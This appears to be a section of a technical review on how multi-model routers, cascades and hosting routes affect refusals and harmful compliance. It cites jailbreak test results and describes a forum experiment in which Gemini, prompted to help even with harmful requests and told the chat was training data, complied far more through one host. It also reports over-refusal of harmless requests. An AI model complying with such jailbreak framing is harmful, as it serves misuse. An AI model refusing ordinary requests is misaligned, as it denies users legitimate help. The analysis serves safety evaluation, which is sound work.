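An operator who chooses a model for its high refusal rate will not necessarily get a safer one. Airavata, for example, refused about 50 times as many harmless requests as Qwen-2.5-7B, but also gave harmful answers about 70 times as often.

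A refusal rate depends on both how readily a model refuses and how well it distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A model that refused at random half the time would refuse half of all harmless requests and answer half of the harmful ones. Models that react to alarming words have a milder form of this problem. Llama-3-8B refused to help create a website for debatable content with a focus on free speech, and Llama-2 refused to explain how to kill a Python process, on the grounds that it could not help harm any living being.

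The near-zero correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032) is less reliable than these examples because it depends heavily on Airavata, whose over-refusal rate is almost four times the next highest. The published OR-Bench rates give a correlation of about −0.02 for all 22 models, close to the reported figure, but about −0.38 without Airavata. The latter would mean that models that refuse more harmless requests tend to comply with fewer harmful ones, although a correlation of this size could easily arise by chance among 21 models. Both correlations are too weak to predict what a particular model will do.

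The audit does not give flip rates, but they can be bounded closely when one model's average is near zero. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave harmful answers to 29.71% of the harmful requests and Qwen-2.5-7B to 0.16%, so the two must have differed on whether to give one for between 29.55% and 29.87% of the requests. This is well above the noise that *The Instability of Safety* found at temperature 0, and a pool containing both models would be very inconsistent. Qwen-2.5-7B and the 72-billion-parameter version, which gave no harmful answers, can have differed on at most 0.16% of the requests.

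The judges introduced more error than the precision of these figures suggests. Across models and test sets, the over-refusal rates they measured were almost perfectly correlated (0.990), but the correlation for harmful compliance was only 0.356. On ToxiGen, the Llama judge gave Llama-3.1-8B a harmful compliance rate of 0.11%, and the Qwen judge gave it 1.12%. A difference of about one percentage point between two models' harmful compliance rates may therefore be due more to the judge than to the models.

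One of the researchers also examined 50 XSTest cases in which the judges disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge in 47 and the Qwen judge in 41. Those agreements total 88, but they could total at most 50 if the judges gave conflicting labels in every case. The check may have counted refusals and safe answers as the same thing, which would make it weak evidence about refusals.

Over-refusal rates also depend on the test set. Airavata's rate is 40.70% on OR-Bench and 1.56% on XSTest, while Teuken-7B's is 4.62% on OR-Bench and 11.11% on XSTest. A router designed to minimize over-refusals would prefer Teuken-7B if it relied on OR-Bench and Airavata if it relied on XSTest. Operators should therefore test their model pools on requests that resemble their own traffic.

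Averages also hide differences between the groups that prompts mention. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of the harmless prompts overall but 16.32% of those that mentioned Jewish people. Airavata gave harmful answers to 4.22% of harmful prompts overall but to 8.99% of those about mental disability. If a router moves traffic from one model to another, the harm may fall mainly on one group of users even when the overall rates hardly change.

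### Models that one product routes between

Few services would put Airavata and Qwen in the same pool, but ChatGPT did combine the models covered in OpenAI's GPT-5 system card. The card includes a test of known jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safeguards). The table shows the share of responses that broke OpenAI's policies, converted from the published scores. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, the fast model, and o3, the reasoning model.

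| Type of request | GPT-5 main (fast) | GPT-5 thinking | GPT-4o (fast) | o3 (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-violent crime | 6.6% | 0.5% | 6.3% | 1.5% |
| Violence | 5.2% | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.8% |
| Abuse, disinformation and hate | 2.2% | 0.1% | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| Sexual content | 3.3% | 0.5% | 3.9% | 0.9% |

For jailbreak prompts about non-violent crime, such as fraud, the fast model produced unsafe output about 13 times as often as the thinking model. The router chose between them partly by prompt complexity, so its choice also affected how well the safeguards held. The same reasoning as for DeepSeek and Qwen implies that the outcome differed between the two models on 6.1% to 7.1% of these prompts. Some of these differences may be noise, but chance cannot explain the difference in their average rates of unsafe output if the test was reasonably large.

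OpenAI reports that recent models perform "close to perfectly" on its older, standard set of harmful requests, so two models can look interchangeable on plain requests and still differ when a user tries to trick them. OpenAI now prefers a set based on real conversations with several turns. On that set, GPT-5 main did significantly better than GPT-4o on violent and non-violent crime, and significantly worse on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation. OpenAI's reviewers rated the failures on sexual exploitation as low in severity.

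Mini models are not consistently more or less safe than larger ones. OpenAI tested GPT-5 thinking and its mini version on difficult prompts about biological weapons, written by specialists with doctorates in relevant fields. The larger model gave unsafe responses to 7.9% of the prompts and the mini version to 6.4%. On a sample of risky prompts resembling real traffic, the rates were 4.3% and 3.2%. The mini version was slightly safer in both tests, but NBC News found GPT-5-mini far easier to jailbreak than GPT-5.

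Both results can be true because OpenAI averaged over many prompts in one field, while NBC News used one jailbreak that happened to work on the mini model. A model can have a high average score and still fail half the time against a particular jailbreak, and a user who knows that jailbreak will see the higher failure rate. Tests of a fallback model should therefore include attacks that the main model resists.

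OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that these two open models from the same family generally came within one or two points of o4-mini, a small reasoning model, on the standard set of harmful requests, and tended to beat it on the conversation-based set. The smaller model did worse than o4-mini on requests about violent crime, but still better than GPT-4o, which does not reason before it replies. The sixfold difference in size between the two open models had less effect on most categories than the gap between GPT-5 main and GPT-5 thinking might suggest.

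### Does size or reasoning predict refusal?

Neither reliably predicts compliance with harmful requests. The OR-Bench results from Al Hasan and Biswas allow three comparisons between a smaller and a larger model.

| Smaller and larger model | Over-refusal rate | Harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5: 7B and 72B | 0.80% and 0.32% | 0.16% and 0.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1: 7B and 32B | 0.26% and 0.13% | 29.71% and 15.69% |
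| Llama: 3.1-8B and 3.3-70B | 3.67% and 0.26% | 0.46% and 4.36% |

In each pair, the larger model refused fewer harmless requests, perhaps because it understood them better. The larger DeepSeek model also complied with harmful requests less often than the smaller one, but the larger Llama model complied more often. The two Llama models come from different releases, so differences in training may explain the increase.

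Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that refusal habits are more stable within a family of models than between families. This is true of Qwen's recent models but doubtful for Llama, whose over-refusal rate on OR-Bench fell from 11.12% for Llama-3-8B to 3.67% for the same-sized Llama-3.1-8B. Their tests of the claim were also not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance). An operator therefore can't assume that a pool of models from one company will refuse consistently.

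The evidence on reasoning is just as mixed. GPT-5 thinking resisted jailbreaks better than the fast model, and OpenAI argues that reasoning helps a model apply specific policies. Yet the DeepSeek models in the audit, which also reason before they answer, had the highest harmful compliance rates on OR-Bench. DeepSeek built its 32B model on a Qwen base, and Qwen's own 32B model gave no harmful answers on the same benchmark. The most likely explanation is that DeepSeek's training taught the model to reason but taught it little about what to refuse.

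*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that the decision to refuse or comply often forms early in a model's reasoning, so the rest of the reasoning may only justify that decision. It also suggests that current defences mostly make reasoning models refuse more, without making them better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested whether models refuse a harmful goal that they have to piece together from fragments of a long text. Two safety-trained versions of DeepSeek's 7B model did better than the original, but they also refused many more harmless requests. Their over-refusal rates on XSTest were 41.2% and 36.4%, compared with 1.6% for the original. A system that routed requests among these three versions would be very inconsistent in what it refused, even though all three have the same ability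 to reason.

However, *ThinkSafe* (2026) found that reasoning matters during safety training. The researchers trained Qwen3 models on example refusals, with and without the reasoning that led to each one. Models trained without the reasoning gave more harmful responses and got worse at reasoning in general. The 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy fell from 77.2% to 57.8%, so the loss of safety may have been part of wider damage to the model.

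These findings can be reconciled. A model may need training on reasoning to learn when to refuse, yet still settle early on whether to refuse once it has learned. The findings don't support a rule that the reasoning model in a pool is always the safer one.

The same holds for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) compared coding agents and found that models of similar competence could differ markedly in how often they did harm. It too attributes the difference to post-training, the stage at which developers teach an already trained model how to behave. A difficulty classifier learns only how competent each model is, so it would miss this difference.

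### One model name, several serving routes

Refusals can be inconsistent even when a system sends every request to the same model. Several companies may host that model, and each can add instructions, filters and settings that the user never sees. When the system falls back from one host to another, refusals may change even though the model's name stays the same.

In June 2026, an independent researcher compared two routes to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and posted the results on an online forum. The researcher sent the same 100 harmful requests at the same time through Google's own interface and through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many hosts. Both routes got the same instructions, which told the model to be as helpful as possible, even with harmful requests, and labelled the conversation as training data. Eleven judge models rated the responses. By their median rating,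 57% of the responses through OpenRouter were harmful, compared with 12% through Google.

The researcher repeated the test three days later. Through OpenRouter, the model again accepted 57 of the 100 requests, as measured by the tag it outputs to mark its decision. But 36 decisions had changed, 18 in each direction.

In the first test, the tags disagreed between the two routes on 51 of 99 requests, and the OpenRouter route complied each time. Google's route accepted 6 requests in the first test and 3 in the second, so between 3 and 9 of its decisions had changed. To correct for noise, we can subtract the average of the two routes' own flip rates from the 52% disagreement rate, which leaves an excess of about 30 percentage points. The true excess is probably smaller, because most of Google's responses had no tag and the count missed some harmful answers among them. As a further check, the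 researcher sent the requests through OpenRouter twice, and the two sets of responses differed about equally often in each direction, as expected from chance.

Most of the disagreement was over medium-severity requests, such as fraud, hacking and piracy. Both routes refused at least 12 of the 14 most dangerous requests.

OpenRouter offered two routes to the model, labelled as two different Google services. The model accepted 27 of the 100 requests through one and 2 through the other, although both routes reported the same dated version of the model. Turning off Google's adjustable content filters made no real difference. The remaining possible causes are differences in hidden instructions, configuration or weights (the numbers that make up the model itself). The researcher thinks hidden instructions are more likely than different weights, because the model often justified its refusals with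 a "strict refusal" rule that was not in the prompt. It cited this rule in 73% of refusals through Google, 11% through one OpenRouter route and none through the other. The model may have invented the rule, or a host may have added it.

*Forty Questions* (2026) supports the idea that the difference lies in how a model is delivered rather than in the model itself. The study used one-word answers to everyday questions to identify the models behind 96 OpenRouter services. In 92 cases, the model was the one advertised. One of the others appeared to be Gemma 4 under the name Llama 4 Maverick, which the host denied, and another seemed to have its reasoning turned off. The study also found that models served by their original developers received extra text through OpenRouter that the user had not sent. This text could change refusals even when the model is the same, although the study did not test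 that.

The Gemini result comes from a single test of one model through one marketplace. The test used a well-known set of requests that developers have had years to train against, a high temperature and, in the main comparison, only one response per request. The researcher checked only 32 responses by hand. The instructions were also unusual. When the researcher changed the label from training data to private conversation, acceptance on the more permissive route fell from 24% to 4%, so ordinary users might see a much smaller gap. OpenRouter's acceptance rate also fell from 57% to 19% in twelve days under the same version name. The test shows that a large gap between routes can occur, but not how common such gaps are.

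Other work suggests the problem may be wider. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) examined open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen on competing hosts and concluded that a model's name is not enough to identify what a customer gets. Hosts can differ, for example, in their safety filters and in how far they compress the model to save memory.

A developer's own products can also differ from each other. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) compared how four models protect vulnerable users through a programming interface and through consumer apps, by text and by voice. A protective behaviour it calls safety confirmation appeared in none of thirty responses through the programming interface, but all four models showed it in at least one app setting. A company that tests a model through the programming interface and then routes app users to it has therefore tested something slightly different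 from what those users get.

For agents, the route also includes the software that runs the model and gives it access to tools. *V³AST-Bench* found that changing this software affected stronger models most. They might cause harm on a task when run with one program but not with another, while weaker models often caused harm with every program. Test results for a strong model in one setting may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour in others.

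### Training a whole pool to one policy

A company that makes all the models in its pool can try to train them to refuse more consistently. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, training every model in the family with a method it calls safe completion.

Older safety training mostly trained models to either help fully or refuse, depending on whether a request was allowed. This works for openly malicious requests but not when the purpose is unclear. A question about how an infection spreads could come from a student or an attacker, and the model can't distinguish them. Safe-completion training focuses on whether the model's output is safe instead of on the user's intent. The model learns to help as much as the safety policy allows, so it might explain the biology in general terms but omit details that could serve as instructions.

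This method should make a pool of models more consistent, since two models can reach the same decision even if they infer different intents. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 thinking was safer and more helpful than o3, which was trained to refuse in the older way, and that its remaining failures were less severe. OpenAI also credits the method for the fast model's improvement on requests about crime.

But in the jailbreak results, the gap between the fast model and the reasoning model was wider in three categories with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o and o3. It grew from 4.8 to 6.1 percentage points for non-violent crime, from 3.7 to 5.1 for violence, and from 1.4 to 2.1 for abuse, disinformation and hate. It shrank slightly for sexual content, from 3.0 to 2.8. GPT-5's reasoning model improved on o3 in every category, while its fast model stayed about where GPT-4o had been, so the same policy apparently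 helped the reasoning model more. On this evidence, a shared policy does not guarantee equal resistance to attack, though the changes are small and a test on ordinary requests might give a different result.

Safe completion also makes consistency harder to measure. If one model answers a question about a dangerous chemical with general safety advice and another answers with a recipe, a flip rate based on refusals would be zero, because neither refused. For models trained in this way, a tester has to assess whether each answer was harmful, and the two judges in the 21-model audit agreed least on that question.

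Services that combine models from several developers do not have this option. They can put one policy in the instructions to every model, but each model will interpret it according to its own training.

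## Where difficulty routers send harmful requests

The amount of harmful content a routed service produces depends on how its models respond to harmful requests and on which of those requests each model receives. Researchers have often measured how models respond, but they have rarely checked where routers send harmful requests, because most router tests use ordinary questions about maths, code or general knowledge.

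### A formula for the whole system

For each model m in the pool, let s(m) be the share of all harmful requests that the router sends to m. Let c(m) be the share of the requests m receives that get a harmful answer. Then

system's harmful compliance rate = sum over all models of s(m) × c(m).

Suppose a router sends 30 of 100 harmful requests to the stronger model, which gives 3 harmful answers, and 70 to the weaker model, which gives 14. The system's rate of harmful answers is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%.

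A published safety test may give the wrong value for c(m), because it averages over all its requests, while a router sends each model only some requests. The earlier example shows how much this can matter. Of its ten harmful requests, the stronger model refused numbers 1 to 5 and the weaker model refused numbers 5 to 9. The comparison below of two routers that could serve this pool assumes that every answer is harmful.

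| | Requests 1 to 5 | Requests 6 to 10 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router A | stronger model, answers none | weaker model, answers one | 1 of 10 |
| Router B | weaker model, answers four | stronger model, answers all five | 9 of 10 |

Each model complies with half of the ten requests, and each router sends half of the requests to each model. An operator using the published averages would therefore expect both routers to have a compliance rate of 50%, but the true rates are 10% and 90%. The operator can find the true rate only by sending harmful requests through the router and reading the replies.

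Uddin and Bauer (2026), in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, raise the same problem for ordinary failures. Existing routers put no limit on how often the cheaper model fails among the requests it receives. Their method sets the routing threshold so that this failure rate stays below a level the operator chooses. "Safety" in their title seems to mean adequate answers rather than refusals of harmful requests, but an operator with enough labelled harmful requests could apply the method to harmful compliance. Fifty would give only a loose limit, because the cheaper model could refuse all 50 it received and still have a true compliance rate as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence.

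### Fifty harmful requests

The clearest measurement comes from Kassem and colleagues, who sent 50 requests from AdvBench, a public set of harmful prompts, through the routers described earlier. For the three open routers, the stronger model was GPT-4o and the weaker was the first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct. When the requests were undisguised, Mistral complied with all of them and GPT-4o with none.

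| Router | Harmful requests sent to the stronger model | Implied harmful compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 4% | 96% |
| BERT classifier | 8% | 92% |
| Llama-based router | 48% | 52% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | 69.3% | unknown |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | 10% | unknown |

The rates in the last column are calculated from the formula, not measured. For matrix factorisation, the implied rate is 0.04 × 0% + 0.96 × 100% = 96%. Using average compliance rates is safe here because a model that complies with every request will comply with whichever ones it receives. The Amazon routers have no implied rate because Kassem and colleagues did not report how often the models behind them complied.

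Sending every request to GPT-4o, the best fixed model in this pool, would have produced no harmful answers. The matrix factorisation and BERT routers lost nearly all of that protection. Each sent four or fewer of the 50 requests to the stronger model, which a coin toss would do less than once in a billion tries, so both were clearly responding to something in these requests. The Llama-based router's result looks like a coin toss.

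The routers may send few harmful requests to the stronger model partly because these requests resemble writing tasks, which the routers tend to treat as easy. This can't be the whole reason, because the BERT router sent 45% of MT Bench's writing prompts to the stronger model but only 8% of the harmful requests. For the matrix factorisation router, the shares were 20% and 4%, but this difference is less certain because MT Bench has only about 20 writing prompts. By contrast, the router divided 200 requests containing personal information fairly evenly between the two models.

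Kassem and colleagues also tested persuasive rewrites of the harmful requests. Mistral still complied with all of them, and GPT-4o's compliance rose to 60%. If the routers had split these requests between the models as in the table, the implied compliance rates would be 98% for matrix factorisation and 80% for random choice. The gap between them would shrink from 46 points to 18, because the choice of model matters less when neither model refuses reliably.

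The experiment is small, and it probably shows routing near its worst. The open routers' shares represent only 2, 4 and 24 requests. The 69.3% figure cannot be a share of 50 requests, since 34 would be 68% and 35 would be 70%, so it must come from a different number of requests or an average. The routers ran at their default threshold, and a lower one would have sent more of the harmful requests to GPT-4o. Another language model judged whether each answer was harmful. Above all, a weaker model that complies with every plainly harmful request must have had very little safety training, and few operators would now choose one. The paper appeared at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026, but the experiment dates from the 2025 preprint and used models that were already old by then.

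### Does the training data explain the result?

Kassem and colleagues suspect that training data led the router to send 48 harmful requests to the weaker model, because 45 of them closely resembled training examples. Those examples could have been labelled for either model, so the resemblance explains the routing only if most of them were labelled for the weaker one.

The paper's figures for MT Bench help to interpret that count. They are "37 out of 87" for the stronger model and "123 out of 73" for the weaker one. The second can't be a proportion, since 123 is larger than 73. However, 87 + 73 and 37 + 123 both equal 160, the number of questions in MT Bench. The most likely reading is that the router sent 87 questions to the stronger model and 73 to the weaker one, while similar training examples favoured the stronger model for 37 questions and the weaker one for 123.

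If so, the training examples favoured the weaker model for 77% of ordinary questions. For harmful requests, the same reading gives 45 of 50, or 90%. This difference is too small to explain why the router sent 46% of the MT Bench questions and 96% of the harmful requests to the weaker model. Kassem and colleagues describe the link between labels and routing on MT Bench as weak, and they found the same pattern for simple code and maths. The labels of similar examples therefore predict the router's choices poorly in general, and their agreement with its choices on harmful requests may be a coincidence.

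The preprint's contradictory remark is that the training examples close to the harmful, coding and maths requests are mostly labelled for the stronger model. This fits how the routers treated code and maths, so the mention of harmful requests may be a slip. Kassem and colleagues add that confirming the imbalance would mean sorting about 100,000 training examples by subject, which would be expensive.

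The published 2026 abstract of the paper by Kassem and colleagues still refers to "potential backdoor vulnerabilities introduced through preference data". A backdoor usually means a weakness that someone planted on purpose, and nothing in the experiment points to that. A more ordinary possibility is that both models refused in many of the training examples, and such ties favour the weaker model. A developer could test either explanation by removing the harmful examples from the training data, retraining the router and resending the same 50 requests.

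### Pools in which the weaker model refuses as well, or better

With two models, the formula can be rearranged. If s is the share of harmful requests that goes to the stronger model,

system's rate = weaker model's rate + s × (stronger model's rate − weaker model's rate).

The router's choices matter only to the extent that the two models differ. The table below applies the shares that Kassem and colleagues measured to three pools. In the middle pool, both models have a hypothetical harmful compliance rate of 2%. The last pool uses the rates that Al Hasan and Biswas measured for two Llama models, 0.46% for the 8B model and 4.36% for the 70B model.

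| | Mistral-7B and GPT-4o | Two models at 2% | Llama 8B and 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model only | 100% | 2% | 0.46% |
| Matrix factorisation | 96% | 2% | 0.62% |
| BERT classifier | 92% | 2% | 0.77% |
| Llama-based router | 52% | 2% | 2.33% |
| Random choice | 50% | 2% | 2.41% |
| Stronger model only | 0% | 2% | 4.36% |

These are also calculations. They assume that each router would divide harmful requests the same way regardless of which models it routes between, and that each model's average rate holds for the requests it receives.

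In the middle pool, routing doesn't change the rate on average, but the router's choices could still move it a little. If the two models fail on different requests, the rate could range from zero, if the router always picks a model that refuses, to 4%, if it picks the model that answers whenever there is one. When both models refuse nearly everything, even the worst possible router can't raise the rate much. For example, no router could have exceeded a rate of 0.16% with the two Qwen models in the 21-model audit.

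The Llama pool reverses the ranking of the routers. Matrix factorisation, the most dangerous router with Mistral, is now the safest because it sends almost all harmful requests to the smaller, stricter model. That model also refused 3.67% of harmless requests, compared with 0.26% for the larger one. If the router misclassified alarming but harmless requests as harmful and sent them the same way, the system would refuse about 3.5% of them.

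The share of harmful requests sent to the stronger model therefore does not measure safety. Amazon's router for Anthropic models sent 10% of them to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the rest to Claude 3 Haiku. This is a sensible way to save money if Haiku refuses such requests as reliably as Sonnet does, but a serious flaw if it does not.

Pools in which the more capable model refuses less are not rare. In *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ranked 12 open models by how well they performed ordinary tasks ("utility") and by how well they refused harmful requests, resisted malicious instructions and handled related tests ("security"). Foundation-Sec-8B, a small model Cisco built for security work, ranked ninth for utility and first for security, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked fourth for utility and ninth for security. A router that moved hard questions from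 the Cisco model to the Qwen model would improve the answers but weaken the refusals.

### Tests of newer routers

Zhang and colleagues also come closest to testing 2026 routers on harmful requests. They collected 38,869 questions, about half of them ordinary tasks and half security tests, and recorded how each of the 12 models handled every question. They then compared existing routers with their own design, which also predicts whether a request is a security matter. The existing routers included R2-Router and RADAR, both published in 2026, which choose a model and a limit on the answer's length.

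The score measures how much of the possible gain over random choice a router achieves at comparable cost. Random choice scores 0, a router that always chose the best option would score 100, and a router that does worse than random choice scores below 0. The table shows scores for four of the existing routers, first on questions from the same sources as their training data and then on questions from new sources.

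| Router | Ordinary, same sources | Security, same sources | Ordinary, new sources | Security, new sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2-Router | 49.4 | 39.1 | 32.5 | 0.3 |
| RADAR (linear version) | 44.9 | 27.4 | 38.3 | 19.9 |
| CARROT-KNN | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.1 | 1.2 |
| NIRT | 32.8 | 17.1 | 26.9 | −14.3 |

R2-Router kept about two thirds of its advantage on ordinary questions from new sources but lost all of it on security questions. But these routers apparently benefited from training data that counted a correct refusal as a good answer, and routers in service may not have such data. A router trained on votes for helpful replies might do worse.

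The security results measure refusals only in part. Requests for harmful content or help with cyberattacks make up 29% of the security questions from the original sources and 15% of those from new ones. The rest test for stereotypes, leaks of private information, fairness in predicting people's incomes and other things. NIRT's negative score could come entirely from these other questions. Zhang and colleagues do not report how often each system complied with harmful requests or what share of those requests each model received, so the formula can't be applied to their routers.

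In tests of Qwen3-Coder-30B, the permitted length of an answer affected safety as well as quality. The model's score on ordinary tasks rose from 10.4% to 79.4% as the limit grew to about 4,000 tokens, but its security score peaked at 120 tokens, enough for a short refusal. A router that sets these limits could therefore make the same model less safe by allowing a long answer to a harmful request because the request looks difficult.

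No published test of a difficulty router built in 2026 seems to give both quantities in the formula. Bhatti and Vaddina's results do not fill this gap because the routers they studied predict harm instead of difficulty. Research that Moslem and Kelleher survey has shown that users can influence which model a router chooses, so the results of any such test would apply only to users who behave like those in the test.

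### When a later turn reaches another model

Everything so far concerns single requests, but Xue and colleagues note that 41% of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chats, have more than one turn. A router that makes a new choice at every turn may use several models in one conversation.

A longer conversation gives a harmful request more chances to reach a permissive model. Suppose one of the two models in a pool always refuses to write a scam letter, the other always writes it, and each turn has an independent 10% chance of going to the permissive one. A person who asks once has a 10% chance of getting the letter, while one who asks on ten turns has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

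Models can also become less safe as a conversation goes on, even when the same model answers every turn. *TAF-MED* (2026) tested eight models in 4,000 three-turn conversations with people who said they intended to treat themselves medically. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. Among conversations that began with a safe reply, the share that later turned unsafe ranged from 24.4% for Grok 4.3 to 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The choice of model for the follow-up therefore matters a great deal, and a router may classify a short follow-up as easy.

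A test of opening messages gives only a rough idea of which model that should be. In *TAF-MED*, four of the 28 pairs of models ranked in one order by unsafe first replies and in the opposite order by later collapse. *SafeMT* (2025), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found Gemini 2.0 Flash much safer than Qwen2-VL-7B except in two-turn conversations. The rate c(m) in the formula therefore needs to be measured separately for early and late turns.

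When a router switches models mid-conversation, the new model has to continue a conversation that another model partly wrote, which neither study tested. Suppose the weaker model has written the scam letter, and the user's request to make it sound more official goes to the stronger model. The conversation now contains a letter that the stronger model would have refused to write, presented as its own earlier work. It might refuse to continue, or it might accept the letter and improve it. If the stronger model refuses first and the router then switches to the weaker one, the earlier refusal might make the weaker model more cautious than it would have been alone.

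In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) measured how switching models mid-conversation affects performance on ordinary tasks. They had each of nine models write the last reply in conversations begun by each of the others, and compared the result with the same model writing the whole conversation. On an instruction-following test, switching changed the success rate by −8 to +13 percentage points. The change was statistically significant for 18 of the 72 pairings, while chance alone would produce about four. On questions about a passage of text, some models stayed consistent with the previous model's answers instead of checking the passage, which was still available to them.

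The effect also occurred between models from the same company. Switching within the GPT-5 family made almost no difference to scores on the questions about a passage, but GPT-5-nano scored about ten points higher on following instructions when GPT-5-mini or GPT-5.2 had written the earlier replies. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) switched between newer models in the Claude and GPT-5.6 families at different points in a conversation, but it too measured the quality of the work, not refusals.

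A similar effect on refusals is plausible. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all replies were safe at the start, but by the eleventh message only about 45% were. Earlier concessions remain in the conversation and may encourage later ones, although according to the study this may not be the only cause. A strict model that takes over from a permissive one would inherit the permissive model's concessions.

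Refusals can also carry over to later messages in a conversation. *The Violation State* (2026) describes ChatGPT conversations in which an earlier violation led to refusals of harmless requests, such as one for a modern kitchen. In 13 of 30 conversations, ChatGPT attributed the refusals to the earlier messages, and in four it suggested starting a new chat. However, a model's explanation of its own refusal is weak evidence of the cause. The cause may be a filter outside the model, and if so, sending the next message to another model would not help.

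The new model also needs to receive the whole conversation. *DailySafe* (2026) changed one earlier user message in each of 60 conversations about everyday risks and kept the final request the same. In one, a driver wants to enter a garage with 2.10 metres of clearance, and an earlier message gives the vehicle's height as either 2.26 or 2.00 metres. GPT-6 Sol supported the plan in 17.2% of trials when the danger was present and 85.0% when it was not, and the three other models tested also changed their advice. A service that shortens the history to save money when it changes models could remove the only message that shows whether a request is dangerous.

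An existing method could test refusals after a switch. Khraishi and colleagues recommend replaying past conversations through a candidate model before it takes over from another, and recording which model wrote each turn. Each test conversation would need four versions, one written entirely by each model and one with a switch in each direction. If the stronger model refuses to polish a scam letter in a conversation it handles alone, but polishes it after the weaker model has written the first draft, the switch has made the service less safe, and testing each model alone would not reveal the problem.

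## What a cascade does when a model refuses

A cascade checks each response before deciding whether to call another model. If the first model refuses, the stopping rule determines whether the user gets that refusal or a second model's answer. Developers usually design stopping rules with maths problems and factual questions in mind.

### How a cascade decides to stop

Most cascades score each response and stop when one reaches a threshold. If no response reaches it, the user gets the last model's response. Cascades differ mainly in where the score comes from.

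Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *FrugalGPT*, trained a separate scorer, a small network that reads the request and the answer and estimates how likely the answer is to be correct. One of their tests used financial headlines, and the task was to say whether each reported the price of gold going up, down, neither, or nothing about it. The cascade worked like this:

1. GPT-J, a very cheap model, answers. If the score is above 0.96, the cascade stops.
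2. Otherwise J1-L answers. If the score is above 0.37, the cascade stops.
3. Otherwise GPT-4 answers, and nothing checks its response.

The cascade cost 80% less than sending every query to GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate, because the cheaper models were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong.

A cascade can also use the model's own confidence. As a model writes, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the cascade can turn these probabilities into a score without another model call. In *Is Escalation Worth It?*, Bouchard (2026) compared nine scores. Five came directly from token probabilities, and the other four came from small predictors trained on those probabilities or on the text.

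A third method asks for several answers and stops if they agree. The answers can come from different models or, as in *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026), from repeated calls to one small model. For the disagreement measure mentioned earlier, Pishehvar and colleagues grouped ten answers by meaning and computed

H = −(sum over groups of p × log p) / log 10,

where p is the share of the ten answers in a group. H is 0 when all ten answers agree and 1 when no two do.

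Some cascades check the form of a response instead. *BudgetMLAgent* (2024), a system of agents for machine-learning tasks, moves to a more expensive model when the current one repeatedly fails to follow the required format or keeps choosing the same action.

### How these rules would treat a refusal

None of these studies measured how its stopping rule handles refusals. The predictions below are inferred from the designs, and related measurements support some of them.

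A scorer trained on correctness would probably rate a refusal low. "I can't help with that" is never the right label for a headline about gold, so any refusals in the training data would be marked wrong. Graders of ordinary tests also mark refusals as wrong. *Fallbacks*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, notes that a refusal typically scores zero and then looks the same as a genuine failure.

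The same refusal could also have different effects depending on which model wrote it, because the models have different thresholds. In the gold-price cascade, a refusal with a score of 0.5 would lead to escalation if it came from GPT-J, but would reach the user if it came from J1-L.

A confidence score is more likely to treat a refusal as a good answer. Many models refuse in stock phrases, and after the first few words the rest is easy to predict. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) found that 72% of GPT-4o's 144 bare refusals, those without an explanation, were identical. But a predictable sentence can hide an uncertain decision. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that a chat model without a reasoning stage has to settle whether to refuse before its first token. Suppose that a refusal is ten tokens long, that the model gave the first token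 a probability of 0.5, and that it gave each of the others 0.99. The average probability per token (the geometric mean) is

(0.5 × 0.99⁹)^(1/10) = 0.92.

This looks confident, although the model was just as likely to start with something else, perhaps an answer. A score based on the least likely token would be 0.5 and might cause an escalation. Bouchard tested both kinds of score on ordinary questions, and their accuracy gains were within one percentage point of each other on all five benchmarks. An operator choosing between them on accuracy would have no reason to notice that they can treat refusals differently.

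Agreement has a stranger effect on open-ended requests. Here is the disagreement score for ten responses to the scam-letter request, assuming that all refusals count as one meaning and every letter has a different meaning.

| Ten responses from the first model | H | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten refusals | 0 | the user gets a refusal |
| Five refusals, five letters | 0.65 | depends on the threshold |
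| Ten letters | 1 | the next model tries |

A model that always refuses would end the cascade, while a model that always writes the letter would trigger escalation to another model, which might refuse. This helps safety, but only by accident. The cascade would also treat ten different wedding speeches as total disagreement, and a consistent but mistaken refusal to explain how to kill a Python process as certainty.

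The assumption that all refusals share one meaning may not hold for newer models. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* describes their refusals as more varied and more likely to include reasons. Pishehvar and colleagues found that extra detail can distort an agreement check. When several answers correctly named Canberra as Australia's capital but added different invented facts, the check recorded near-total disagreement. They fixed this by extracting a short final answer from each response before comparing them. Without a similar step, a cascade could treat ten refusals that cite different reasons as ten different answers and escalate the request, even though the model refused every time.

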